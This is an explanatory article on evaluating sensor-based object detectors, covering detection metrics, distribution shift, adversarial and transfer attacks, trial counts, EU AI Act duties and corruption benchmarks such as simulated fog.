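# Testing Sensor-Based Detection Systems Against Degraded and Hostile Conditions: Why Benchmark Scores Can Mislead

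## What a detection score measures

Object detection means identifying which objects are present in sensor data and where each one is. The program that does this, a detector, is almost always a neural network trained on large numbers of labelled recordings. Cars carry detectors for other vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. Other detectors look for drones over an airfield or weapons in security footage. To measure how well a detector works, its developers run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of recordings in which people have already marked the right answers, and summarize the results as a score.

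Most benchmark recordings come from working sensors in ordinary conditions, with nobody trying to defeat the detector. In use, the same detector will encounter fog, dirty lenses, failed sensors and, in some jobs, deliberate interference by an opponent. How much its performance drops depends on details that a single score leaves out, starting with the physics of the sensor.

### Cameras, LiDAR and radar

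Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, class the camera as a passive sensor because it measures light that is already there. The lens focuses that light onto a grid of pixels, which record its brightness and colour. The detail in the image helps a detector tell a pedestrian from a postbox, but the image does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from geometry. Poor lighting degrades the image, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) gives night driving and direct sun as the typical cases.

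LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is an active sensor. It sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. If an echo arrives after a time $t$, the surface that reflected it lies at a distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves it by 15 centimetres. (Some units measure a shift in frequency instead of a delay.) Sweeping the beam across the scene produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of reflecting points. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces among the things that weaken or scatter the signal, along with internal faults such as a fading laser or a worn scanning mechanism.

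Radar uses radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, to measure an object's range, angle and speed. It is unaffected by darkness and little affected by weather, but it gives a coarse picture. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that pedestrians reflect radar weakly and that metal objects tend to cause false detections. Echoes that bounce off a second surface on the way back can also produce ghost targets.

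Sunlight can blind a camera but does not affect radar, so many vehicles carry several kinds of sensor and combine their data. Engineers call this sensor fusion.

### From measurements to boxes

A detector outputs a list of entries, each with a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a camera image, the box has four numbers, two for its position and two for its size. In three dimensions it has seven, with three for position, three for size and one for the direction the object faces.

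Most detectors generate far more boxes internally than they report. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes the usual way to filter them. A threshold removes boxes with low confidence, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Non-maximum suppression starts with the most confident box, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and then moves down the list. A person picks the threshold, and a low one lets through more real objects but also more false detections.

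To mark the output, a scorer has to decide when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area (or volume) that the two boxes share, divided by the area (or volume) that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A perfect overlap scores 1 and no overlap scores 0, but the score falls quickly with misalignment. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width, scores only 0.5. Gammelli and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.7 as the typical minimum scores for a correct three-dimensional detection. At 0.7, a box that fits a 4.5-metre car perfectly but sits 80 centimetres too far forward counts as wrong.

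### Precision, recall and their averages

Once the scorer has fixed a pass mark, every reported box is either a true positive or a false positive, and every real object without a matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all reported boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{all real objects}}.$$

Suppose a scene contains five pedestrians and a detector proposes six boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident and shows, for each one, what both ratios would be if the threshold were just below that box's confidence.

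| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With the threshold at 0.65, the detector reports four boxes, three of them correct, and finds three of the five people. At 0.35, it finds four people but also raises a second false alarm. The detector is the same in both cases, so a precision or recall figure means little without the threshold used to produce it.

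Average precision (AP) is a way around having to choose. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the steps: move the threshold through all its values, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. By the usual convention, each level of recall gets the best precision available at that level or beyond it. For the five pedestrians this gives

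$$0.4 \times 1.00 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.67 + 0.2 \times 0 \approx 0.68.$$

The last term is zero because the detector misses the fifth pedestrian at every threshold. Averaging AP over all object classes gives the mean average precision (mAP), the main score in most detection benchmarks.

Different benchmarks compute this score differently. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the version for COCO, a widely used image collection with 80 object categories. This version samples the curve at 101 levels of recall and averages the result over ten IoU pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95. Sampling the pedestrian curve at 101 levels, with a single pass mark, gives 0.69 instead of 0.68. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) reports a wider gap of about 3 points between scores from two standard programs for the same model, so a lead of a point or two between detectors from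 different papers may be due to the scoring software.

mAP covers every confidence threshold, whereas a system in use generally runs at one. It also doesn't account for where a missed object was, so missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement lowers the score as much as missing one in the road directly ahead.

For tests with an opponent, researchers often also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's intended effect. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that researchers define success to suit the attack they study. One paper counts an image as a success when the detector gives the victim object the attacker's chosen label at an IoU above 0.3. Another treats a detection as intact only if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its confidence passes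 a threshold that varies with the detector. Winter and colleagues conclude that success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

The IoU threshold can also overstate an attack's success. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on LiDAR, counts a real vehicle as hidden if no predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with it. A detector that reports the vehicle with a box 80 centimetres out of place is therefore scored as missing it, even though a car could still brake for the displaced box. A careful tester also runs the same trials without the attack, because if the detector already misses one target in ten, an attack that does nothing can show a success rate of 10%.

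### The held-out test and what it assumes

Any of these scores is worthless if the detector was trained on the test data, because a large network can memorise the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the remedy the whole field relies on. Researchers split the data in two, do whatever they like with the training part, and rank the models on the other part. A detector's clean accuracy is its performance on held-out data that nobody has degraded or tampered with.

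The split protects against memorising, and it does so under an assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a contract: the training examples and the test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of scenes with the same frequencies. A user needs the contract to cover future data too. Write $P$ for the mix in the benchmark, $Q$ for the mix in use, and $R$ for the error rate of a detector $f$. Then

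$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \big(R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big).$$

A held-out test estimates the first term, and more test data makes the estimate more precise. More data from the same conditions does not, by itself, estimate the bracketed term. For example, testing on ten times as many sunny frames does not measure how well the detector works in snow.

Some differences between a benchmark and the conditions where a detector is used are easier to correct for than others. If a city has more night traffic than the benchmark but the same objects should still get the same labels, only the inputs have changed (covariate shift). If it has more cyclists, the frequency of the labels has changed (label shift). A tester can often correct for either by reweighting the results, provided that the test set contains enough night scenes or cyclists. The hardest case is a change in which label is correct for the same input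 (concept shift), for instance when a new customer wants people on electric scooters reported as vehicles but the training data labelled them as pedestrians.

Hardt adds an observation from image classification, the simpler task of naming what a picture shows. The ranking of models carries over to new datasets surprisingly well, but the accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. If detectors behave the same way, a benchmark is a decent guide for someone choosing between two of them and a poor one for someone who has to say how many pedestrians the chosen one will miss. (The evidence comes from data that nobody had tampered with, so it offers no assurance that rankings hold up under attack.)

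In automated driving, the operational design domain formally specifies the roads, weather and traffic for which a manufacturer intends a system, so that claims about the system can be kept within the evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain as part of the claim. A result from dry motorways supports a claim about dry motorways, and extending it to wet city streets requires new measurements.

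### An average for chance, a minimum for choice

Rain, dust and failing pixels degrade sensor data without anyone having chosen them. Such a degradation, a corruption in the language of the field, turns up with some frequency that a tester can try to estimate, and the natural summary is an average. An opponent chooses. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two cases side by side for image classifiers. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which both come. If $c$ is a corruption, drawn from a set $C$ roughly as often as it occurs in the world, robustness to corruption is

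$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

the chance of a right answer, averaged over corruptions. Against an opponent who may add a disturbance $\delta$ of limited size $b$, the quantity of interest is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

the chance of a right answer under the worst disturbance within the limit.

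Read literally, the second formula lets the opponent choose only one disturbance for all images. Winter and colleagues define the attack separately for each image, as a search for the $\delta$ that maximises the model's error on that input. The minimum is then taken for each image separately, so accuracy can only be equal to or lower than it is with a single shared disturbance. This fits their remark that a single pattern for all images is generally less effective than one tailored to each image.

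Few opponents in the field can edit pixels. What they can do is bring about, or wait for, certain conditions. For a detector in use, the two formulas therefore become

$$\text{average} = \sum_{k} w_k\, a_k, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{k \in K} a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the share of targets that the detector finds in condition $k$, $w_k$ is how often that condition occurs, and $K$ is the set of conditions within the opponent's reach.

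An invented detector shows how far apart these can lie. It finds 98% of targets in clear weather, 75% in rain and 40% in glare. Clear weather makes up 90% of the test set, rain 8% and glare 2%. The score is

$$0.90 \times 98\% + 0.08 \times 75\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 88.2\% + 6.0\% + 0.8\% = 95\%.$$

An opponent who can wait for glare, or cause it, faces a detector that finds 40%.

The score is calculated correctly and is accurate for that mix of weather. Glare has too little weight to affect it much, so if the detector went completely blind in glare, the score would only fall from 95% to 94.2%. If an opponent arranged glare for half of all encounters and left the rest to chance, the detection rate would be about 68%. Weighting the three conditions equally gives 71%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark similarly weights fifteen types of corruption equally, which keeps a rare condition from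 having almost no effect on the score. The result is still an average, though, and an opponent does not have to spread attacks evenly.

The 40% is also an average over all the glare in the test set, and some sun angles will be worse than others. Glare on a wet road may be worse than either glare or rain alone. An opponent who can choose among these conditions could push the detection rate below 40%. One who can neither produce glare nor wait for it is left with rain, where the detection rate is 75%. The rate that applies depends on which conditions the opponent can produce or wait for, so a tester has to establish that before the test.

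### Two ways to misread a score

Clean accuracy may reveal little about accuracy under attack. The invented example shows how weather alone can make a clean score misleading, and deliberate interference can make it more so. In *ATLAS*, the detector with the best clean mAP, 74.9, kept that score in a test where it reported half of the simulated phantom vehicles as real. Good results under random degradation don't guarantee resistance to attack either. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier substantially steadier under everyday disturbances.

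The opposite mistake is to read an attack's success rate in the laboratory as the failure rate of a complete system. An ASR usually counts wrong boxes. Before a wrong box causes an accident, the attack may also have to get through further frames, other sensors, tracking software and a planner that decides whether to brake, depending on the system. Zhang and colleagues simulated their attacks, scored the detectors' output and left testing with real spoofing hardware to future work. Their 50% is the rate at which simulated phantoms got past one detector. Such phantoms might stop a car far less often, or just as often if the car brakes for a single false box.

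## Choosing the conditions, the opponent and the number of trials

The 50% success rate for phantom vehicles in *ATLAS* comes from one detector, one kind of attack and one simulated set-up, and it may change if any of these changes. Before a test starts, testers have to fix the operating conditions, describe the opponent, and choose where to run the trials and how many to run. They should put these decisions in writing, because once the results are in, it is tempting to leave out the foggy runs or relax the definition of a hit.

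### Operating conditions

The operational design domain sets the outer limits of the test, and the tester has to pick values within them for weather, lighting, range, speed and the state of the sensors. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, four ranges, three speeds and four sensor states (everything working, a dirty lens, a dead camera, a dead LiDAR) make 960 combinations. Running 60 trials of each would take 57,600 trials, more than any test track can handle. To estimate average performance, the tester can sample combinations about as often as they occur in use. To look for the worst case, it makes more sense to concentrate on difficult combinations within the opponent's reach.

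Range and speed limit how much data the detector gets. The number of laser pulses that hit an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a pedestrian at 80 metres returns about a sixteenth as many LiDAR points as one at 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to close from 80 metres to 30, so a sensor running at ten frames a second has 36 frames in which to detect the pedestrian, compared with 18 at 100 km/h.

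Conditions can also compound the effect of an attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests adversarial patches, which are printed or displayed patterns computed to make a model fail. The patches came from work on image classifiers, and on their own they lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, only from 36.9 to 33.6. With natural noise added to the images, it fell to 20.9. The comparison doesn't include noise alone, so a reader cannot tell how much of the further loss is due to the noise and how much to the combination. To find out, a tester has to run all four cases: clean, noise only, patch only, and both.

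### What the opponent wants and can do

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The attacker may want the detector to miss a real object (a hiding attack), report an object that is not there (an appearing attack), or mislabel an object. Other attackers may try to cause so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention, or to slow the detector until its results come too late.

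*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes attacks on a system's integrity, which make it give wrong answers, from attacks on its availability, which keep users from getting timely answers. A tester who measures only accuracy will miss the damage from attacks on availability.

The choice of score makes a large difference even among wrong answers. Winter and colleagues compared four published attacks on a common scale. They ran seven COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test set, another standard photo collection, and required an IoU of 0.5 throughout. Besides mAP, they reported two scores of their own. One is average precision with all classes merged, which measures whether the detector still finds objects, whatever it labels them. The other is the share of real objects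 that the detector both finds and labels correctly.

EBAD, an attack designed to cause wrong labels, cut the first of these by 19.5% on the detector YOLOv3, the second by 51% and mAP by 74.5%. The measured damage therefore depends heavily on the score used. The 19.5% figure is the most relevant for a car that brakes for anything in its path. A system that has to tell a drone from a bird should be judged on labels as well.

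PhantomSponges, another of the four attacks, adds large numbers of nonexistent objects to overload non-maximum suppression, partly to slow the detector down. It is the mildest attack in the benchmark by mAP, reducing YOLOv3's score by only 16%, but mAP doesn't measure how long a detector takes.

Testers also have to specify in the threat model how the opponent reaches the detector. All four attacks change the image file after the camera has recorded it, which requires access to the data on its way to the detector. Someone standing at the roadside has no such access, but can put up a printed pattern or send signals at a sensor. Winter and colleagues left out physical attacks because printing quality, lighting and camera angle are hard to standardise. They also left out patches, because a patch is visible by design and its size or conspicuousness cannot be measured on the same scale as the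 small pixel changes the other attacks make. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well a detector would withstand an attack from the roadside.

For attacks on image files, the budget is usually a limit on how far any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. Under CAA, an attack that exploits the context around objects, a detector called DETR lost 24% of its mAP at a setting of 10 and 55% at a setting of 30. The settings of different attacks are not interchangeable, because the number limits the total change in EBAD but the change at each step of the calculation in CAA. A third attack, OSFD, changed pixels by up to 7 when set to 5.

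Even a properly enforced limit may not match what a person would notice. Winter and colleagues also measured visual difference with LPIPS, a score based on how neural networks represent two images, which tracks human judgement better than pixel counts do. OSFD made the smallest maximum change of any attack in the comparison, but by LPIPS it would be clearly more visible than EBAD, scoring 0.19 against 0.11 for EBAD at a setting of 10. Neither measure matters much if nobody will look at the images.

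Time also limits what an attacker can do. On the graphics card in these tests, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. A camera delivers a new frame in a fraction of a second, so an opponent with similar hardware could not compute any of these attacks live against a moving scene. PhantomSponges uses the same pattern for every image, so the attacker can prepare it in advance.

Tests should include simple attacks as well as elaborate ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Phishing pages differ greatly from road scenes, but an opponent who can hide behind a tarpaulin has little reason to compute an adversarial patch. Testing with a tarpaulin is also cheap.

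### What the opponent knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack by how much the opponent knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the opponent knows everything about it, including its structure, its training data and any defences (an attack designed around a defence is called adaptive). In a black-box attack, the opponent knows little or nothing about the model's workings but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. In a grey-box attack, the opponent has partial knowledge, for instance of the model's structure but not of the values it learned in training.

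White-box access is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues justify as a way to test against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what most opponents could do, and recent methods typically succeed against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Whether an opponent can make that many queries depends on the product. Anyone can buy a consumer security camera and experiment on it at home, but it is much harder to experiment on a detector inside a military base.

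An opponent who cannot query the target can compute an attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Winter and colleagues tested this method, called a transfer attack, extensively. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each of five detectors lost to attacks computed on other detectors. Where the researchers tried several surrogates, it gives the largest loss.

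| Target detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Loss to CAA | Loss to EBAD | Loss to OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 78.9 | 41% | 39% | 97% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.3 | 55% | 54% | 93% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 86.9 | 16% | 17% | 86% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet (convolutional) | 87.5 | 11% | 12% | 84% |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 89.6 | 4% | 5% | 40% |

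The backbone is the part of a detector that turns the image into features. Convolutional networks build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers use a mechanism called attention to relate parts of the image to one another. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

Their figures support the narrower claim that only DINO, which has transformers both in its backbone and on top of it, held up against OSFD. DETR, which puts a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, lost 93% of its mAP, and Mask R-CNN, which had a transformer backbone in this test, lost 86%. DINO with a Swin-L backbone also has about 217 million parameters, over five times as many as DETR, and it had the best clean score. One detector is not enough to tell which of these features protected it.

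DINO's result also depended on the surrogate. OSFD lowered DINO's score by 15% when computed on Faster R-CNN, 27% on YOLOv3 and 40% on Mask R-CNN. (Winter and colleagues quote the 27% in their discussion, but their full results include the 40%.) The Mask R-CNN in this test has a smaller backbone from the same Swin family as DINO's. That fits a finding in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), where attacks transferred mainly between models with the same type of backbone, even when the backbones differed in depth. An opponent who chose a surrogate more similar to DINO might lower its score by more than 40%.

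Nobody in the benchmark attacked DINO directly, largely because the software for most existing attacks is older and does not support it. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, did. With full access to the model, they computed pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 that scrambled its attention. DINO with the Swin-L backbone fell from 56.8 mAP to 1.4. Random noise of the same size left it at 56.2, so the damage came from the design of the disturbance and not its size. For comparison, they list earlier transfer attacks with twice the pixel limit, which left DINO between 42 and 51. (They use the stricter COCO version of mAP, so their scores are not on the same scale as the ones in the table.)

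Even transfer attacks worked well between related detectors. An attack that Jayasundara and colleagues computed on DETR cut the score of a DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2 to 12.2. Winter and colleagues found that an opponent with older, mostly convolutional surrogates would have trouble attacking one modern detector. This is useful if the opponent really is limited to such surrogates, but it is weak evidence that the detector itself is robust.

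Results for patches are similarly mixed. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on roadside infrastructure, patches made on a transformer-based detector fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time. Patches made on YOLO models fooled the transformer only 16% to 62% of the time and Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30%. Yet *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which uses a different method, reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the tester chose an attack that transfers poorly.

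It helps to compare a transfer result with a direct attack on the same target. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), a study of detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images, a patch made on one model succeeded 91% of the time against another model, C2Former, and 59% of the time against a third, COMO. A patch made on COMO itself succeeded only 64% of the time, so most of the gap is there because COMO is harder to fool, not because the patch transferred poorly.

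A random pattern of the same size is another useful comparison, for the same reason that Jayasundara and colleagues tried random noise. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made on convolutional detectors also fool transformer-based classifiers, but leaves the comparison with random noise to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, part of the effect could come from the patch covering some of the picture.

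### Where to run the test

The cheapest way to test a detector is on recordings. The tester adds artificial fog or an attacker's pixel changes to the files and runs the detector on them. Every detector gets the same input, and thousands of trials can run overnight. But the added fog or pixel changes bypass the effects and processing that normally come between the scene and the detector, such as lens blur, automatic exposure, compression and resizing.

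Winter and colleagues found that one of these steps, resizing the altered images back to their original dimensions, can undo most of an attack's effect. An attack called AFOG lowered DETR's score from 80.3 mAP on clean images to 13.2, and resizing raised it back to 66.6. Jayasundara and colleagues followed the AFOG study's experimental set-up, so their near-zero scores may be just as fragile.

In a simulation, software generates both the scene and the sensor data. The tester can set the density of the fog or the speed of the car, and can replay the same near-collision with one detail changed, at no risk to anyone. The results depend on how accurately the software simulates the sensor. If it doesn't model lens flare, the test cannot find failures caused by lens flare. A simulation can also produce failures that would never happen on the road, for instance because computer-generated surfaces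 look different from those in the detector's training data.

A physical test puts a real sensor in front of a real target, on a track or in a hall. The tester can still measure the distance and angle and repeat a run, without relying on a model of the optics. But outdoors the tester can't control the weather, the background hardly changes, and a crew may complete only a few dozen runs before dark.

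A field trial tests the complete system where people will use it, with its usual operators and sometimes with a team playing the opponent. It can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a spider on the lens or an operator who has muted the alarm. However, the tester can't control most of the conditions, and no two runs are quite alike. To know what the detector missed, the tester also needs a separate record of what was there, such as data from position trackers on the target drones.

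These settings work best in combination. A tester can search thousands of conditions in files or simulation, then take the worst ones to the track. A few that looked harmless are worth testing there too. If the detector fails on those, the simulation has missed something that the tester would not have found by rechecking only the predicted failures.

### How many trials

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 60 runs of a track test. Its failure rate in those conditions could still be well above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

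$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 runs the limit is 5% (4.9% without the approximation). The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 50 would complete 60 runs without a miss about 30% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single miss in 60 runs raises the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

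The limit on the success rate applies only to the attack and conditions tested. Sixty failures with one patch don't limit how often a better patch could succeed.

Searching for the worst case can make an ineffective attack look effective. Suppose a tester tries 20 patches, ten runs each, on a detector that misses 10% of targets anyway. Even if none of the patches has any effect, there is a 77% chance that at least one will have three or more misses in its ten runs. Reporting that patch as "30% effective" would mistake chance for an effect. The tester can avoid this error by retesting the best-looking patch on fresh runs and reporting only the second result.

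### Why frames are not trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and video frames are far from independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. Suppose a car drives past a target 10 times and the camera records 100 frames each time. Let $N$ be the total number of frames, $m$ the number per pass and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of any two frames from the same pass. Correlation makes the variance of the average result larger than it would be for independent frames, by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing by that factor gives the number of independent frames that would carry as much information:

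$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} = \frac{1000}{50.5} \approx 20.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the thousand frames are equivalent to about twenty independent ones. Doubling the frame rate to get 2,000 frames from the same ten passes raises the effective number only from 19.8 to 19.9, and no frame rate can raise it above 20, the number of passes divided by $\rho$. Spreading the original 1,000 frames over 20 passes raises it to about 39.

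If the 1,000 frames contain no misses and are treated as independent, the estimated upper limit on the failure rate is below 0.3%. With an effective number of 20, the limit is about 14%. Even that figure is uncertain, because $\rho$, the correlation between misses, cannot be estimated from data without any misses and has to come from another source.

It is usually safer to count each pass as one trial. The tester decides beforehand what counts as a successful pass, for example that the detector reports the pedestrian before the car comes within 40 metres and does not lose the detection afterwards. Ten successes out of ten are then still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% of passes. This is less impressive than a thousand perfect frames, but closer to what the test established. Even the 26% limit may be too optimistic if all ten passes took place on the same afternoon with the same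 person in the same coat.

### What rules and guidance require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether in the system itself or in its environment, and resist manipulation by outsiders, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates natural changes in the data, such as those caused by a new X-ray machine, from adversarial ones. A provider that had measured accuracy only on clean data would have addressed only part of the article.

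Article 15 sets no pass marks or number of trials, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, whether robustness testing covers all relevant scenarios requires judgement in context. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The dates were moved because technical standards were late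 and there were delays in setting up national authorities, according to the regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex.

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many detectors. Section B of Annex I lists products with their own safety laws, including cars and aircraft, and the amendment added machinery. Most of the Act does not cover high-risk AI in these products, and EU lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into those laws instead. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit real-world testing of such systems under national rules. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

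The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and applies to any sector. It gives testers a vocabulary for the opponent's goals, abilities and knowledge. It recommends strong adaptive attacks for evaluating defences, but does not recommend an acceptable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues describe testing models that combine several kinds of data as an open challenge, which is a problem for anyone testing a car with cameras and radar. OECD.AI's entry for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still listed the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

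Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, design errors or random hardware faults. Vehicle cybersecurity has a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a team that tests a detector against fog and an attacker will probably need both documents. ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional, and ISO must extend, replace or withdraw it after three years.

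## Testing under noise, weather, occlusion and sensor loss

Thick fog, heavy snow and broken cameras are rare, so recording and labelling enough real examples is slow and expensive. Testers usually use software to degrade clean recordings instead. The original labels stay correct, since adding fog to a picture does not move the car in it. Testers can also run the same detector on the same scene with and without the fog.

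### How a corruption benchmark works

The tester starts with a clean held-out test set and a list of corruptions, and writes a program that applies each corruption at several strengths, or severities. Twenty-seven corruptions at five severities produce 135 damaged copies of the test set. The detector then runs on every copy without any retraining or adjustment. If $P_{c,s}$ is its score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, $C$ is the list of corruptions and $S$ is the number of severities, the overall score under corruption is a plain average:

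$$P_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} P_{c,s}.$$

There are two common ways to compare this with the clean score $P_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\text{absolute drop} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{cor}}, \qquad \text{retained performance} = \frac{P_{\text{cor}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

(Retained performance also goes by "resistance ability", "resilience score" and "relative performance under corruption", depending on the paper.)

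A detector can lose more points on one dataset but a larger share of its score on another. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) took the fifteen corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for image classifiers and applied them to three detection datasets. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 80.5 to 48.6 on Pascal VOC, a collection of fairly simple photos, and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, which shows streets with many small objects. The detector lost more points on Pascal VOC (31.9 against 24.2), but it kept 60% of its score there and only a third on Cityscapes. The point drops are also not directly comparable, because Pascal VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5 and Cityscapes averages over stricter ones.

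Retained performance can make a poor detector look good. A detector whose score falls from 40 on clean data to 36 on corrupted data retains 90%, while one that falls from 80 to 64 retains 80%, despite scoring far higher in both conditions. Michaelis and colleagues ask for the clean score, the corrupted score and their ratio to be reported together, and they rank detectors by the corrupted score.

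### What the damage does to the data

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatter daylight into it. In the standard model, the contrast of an object at distance $d$ shrinks by a factor $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ describes the density of the fog. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo shrinks by $e^{-2\beta d}$, on top of the usual loss with distance. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, so the sensor can record points where there is no object.

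Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes the extinction coefficient $\beta$ about $3/V$. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of ten corruptions for detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR, simulates fog with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. If fog weakens laser light and visible light equally, the echo from a car 30 metres away keeps about 55%, 30% and 3% of its clear-air strength at these three levels. The echo weakens by a factor of almost 2 between the first and second levels, and by a factor of about 10 between the second and third.

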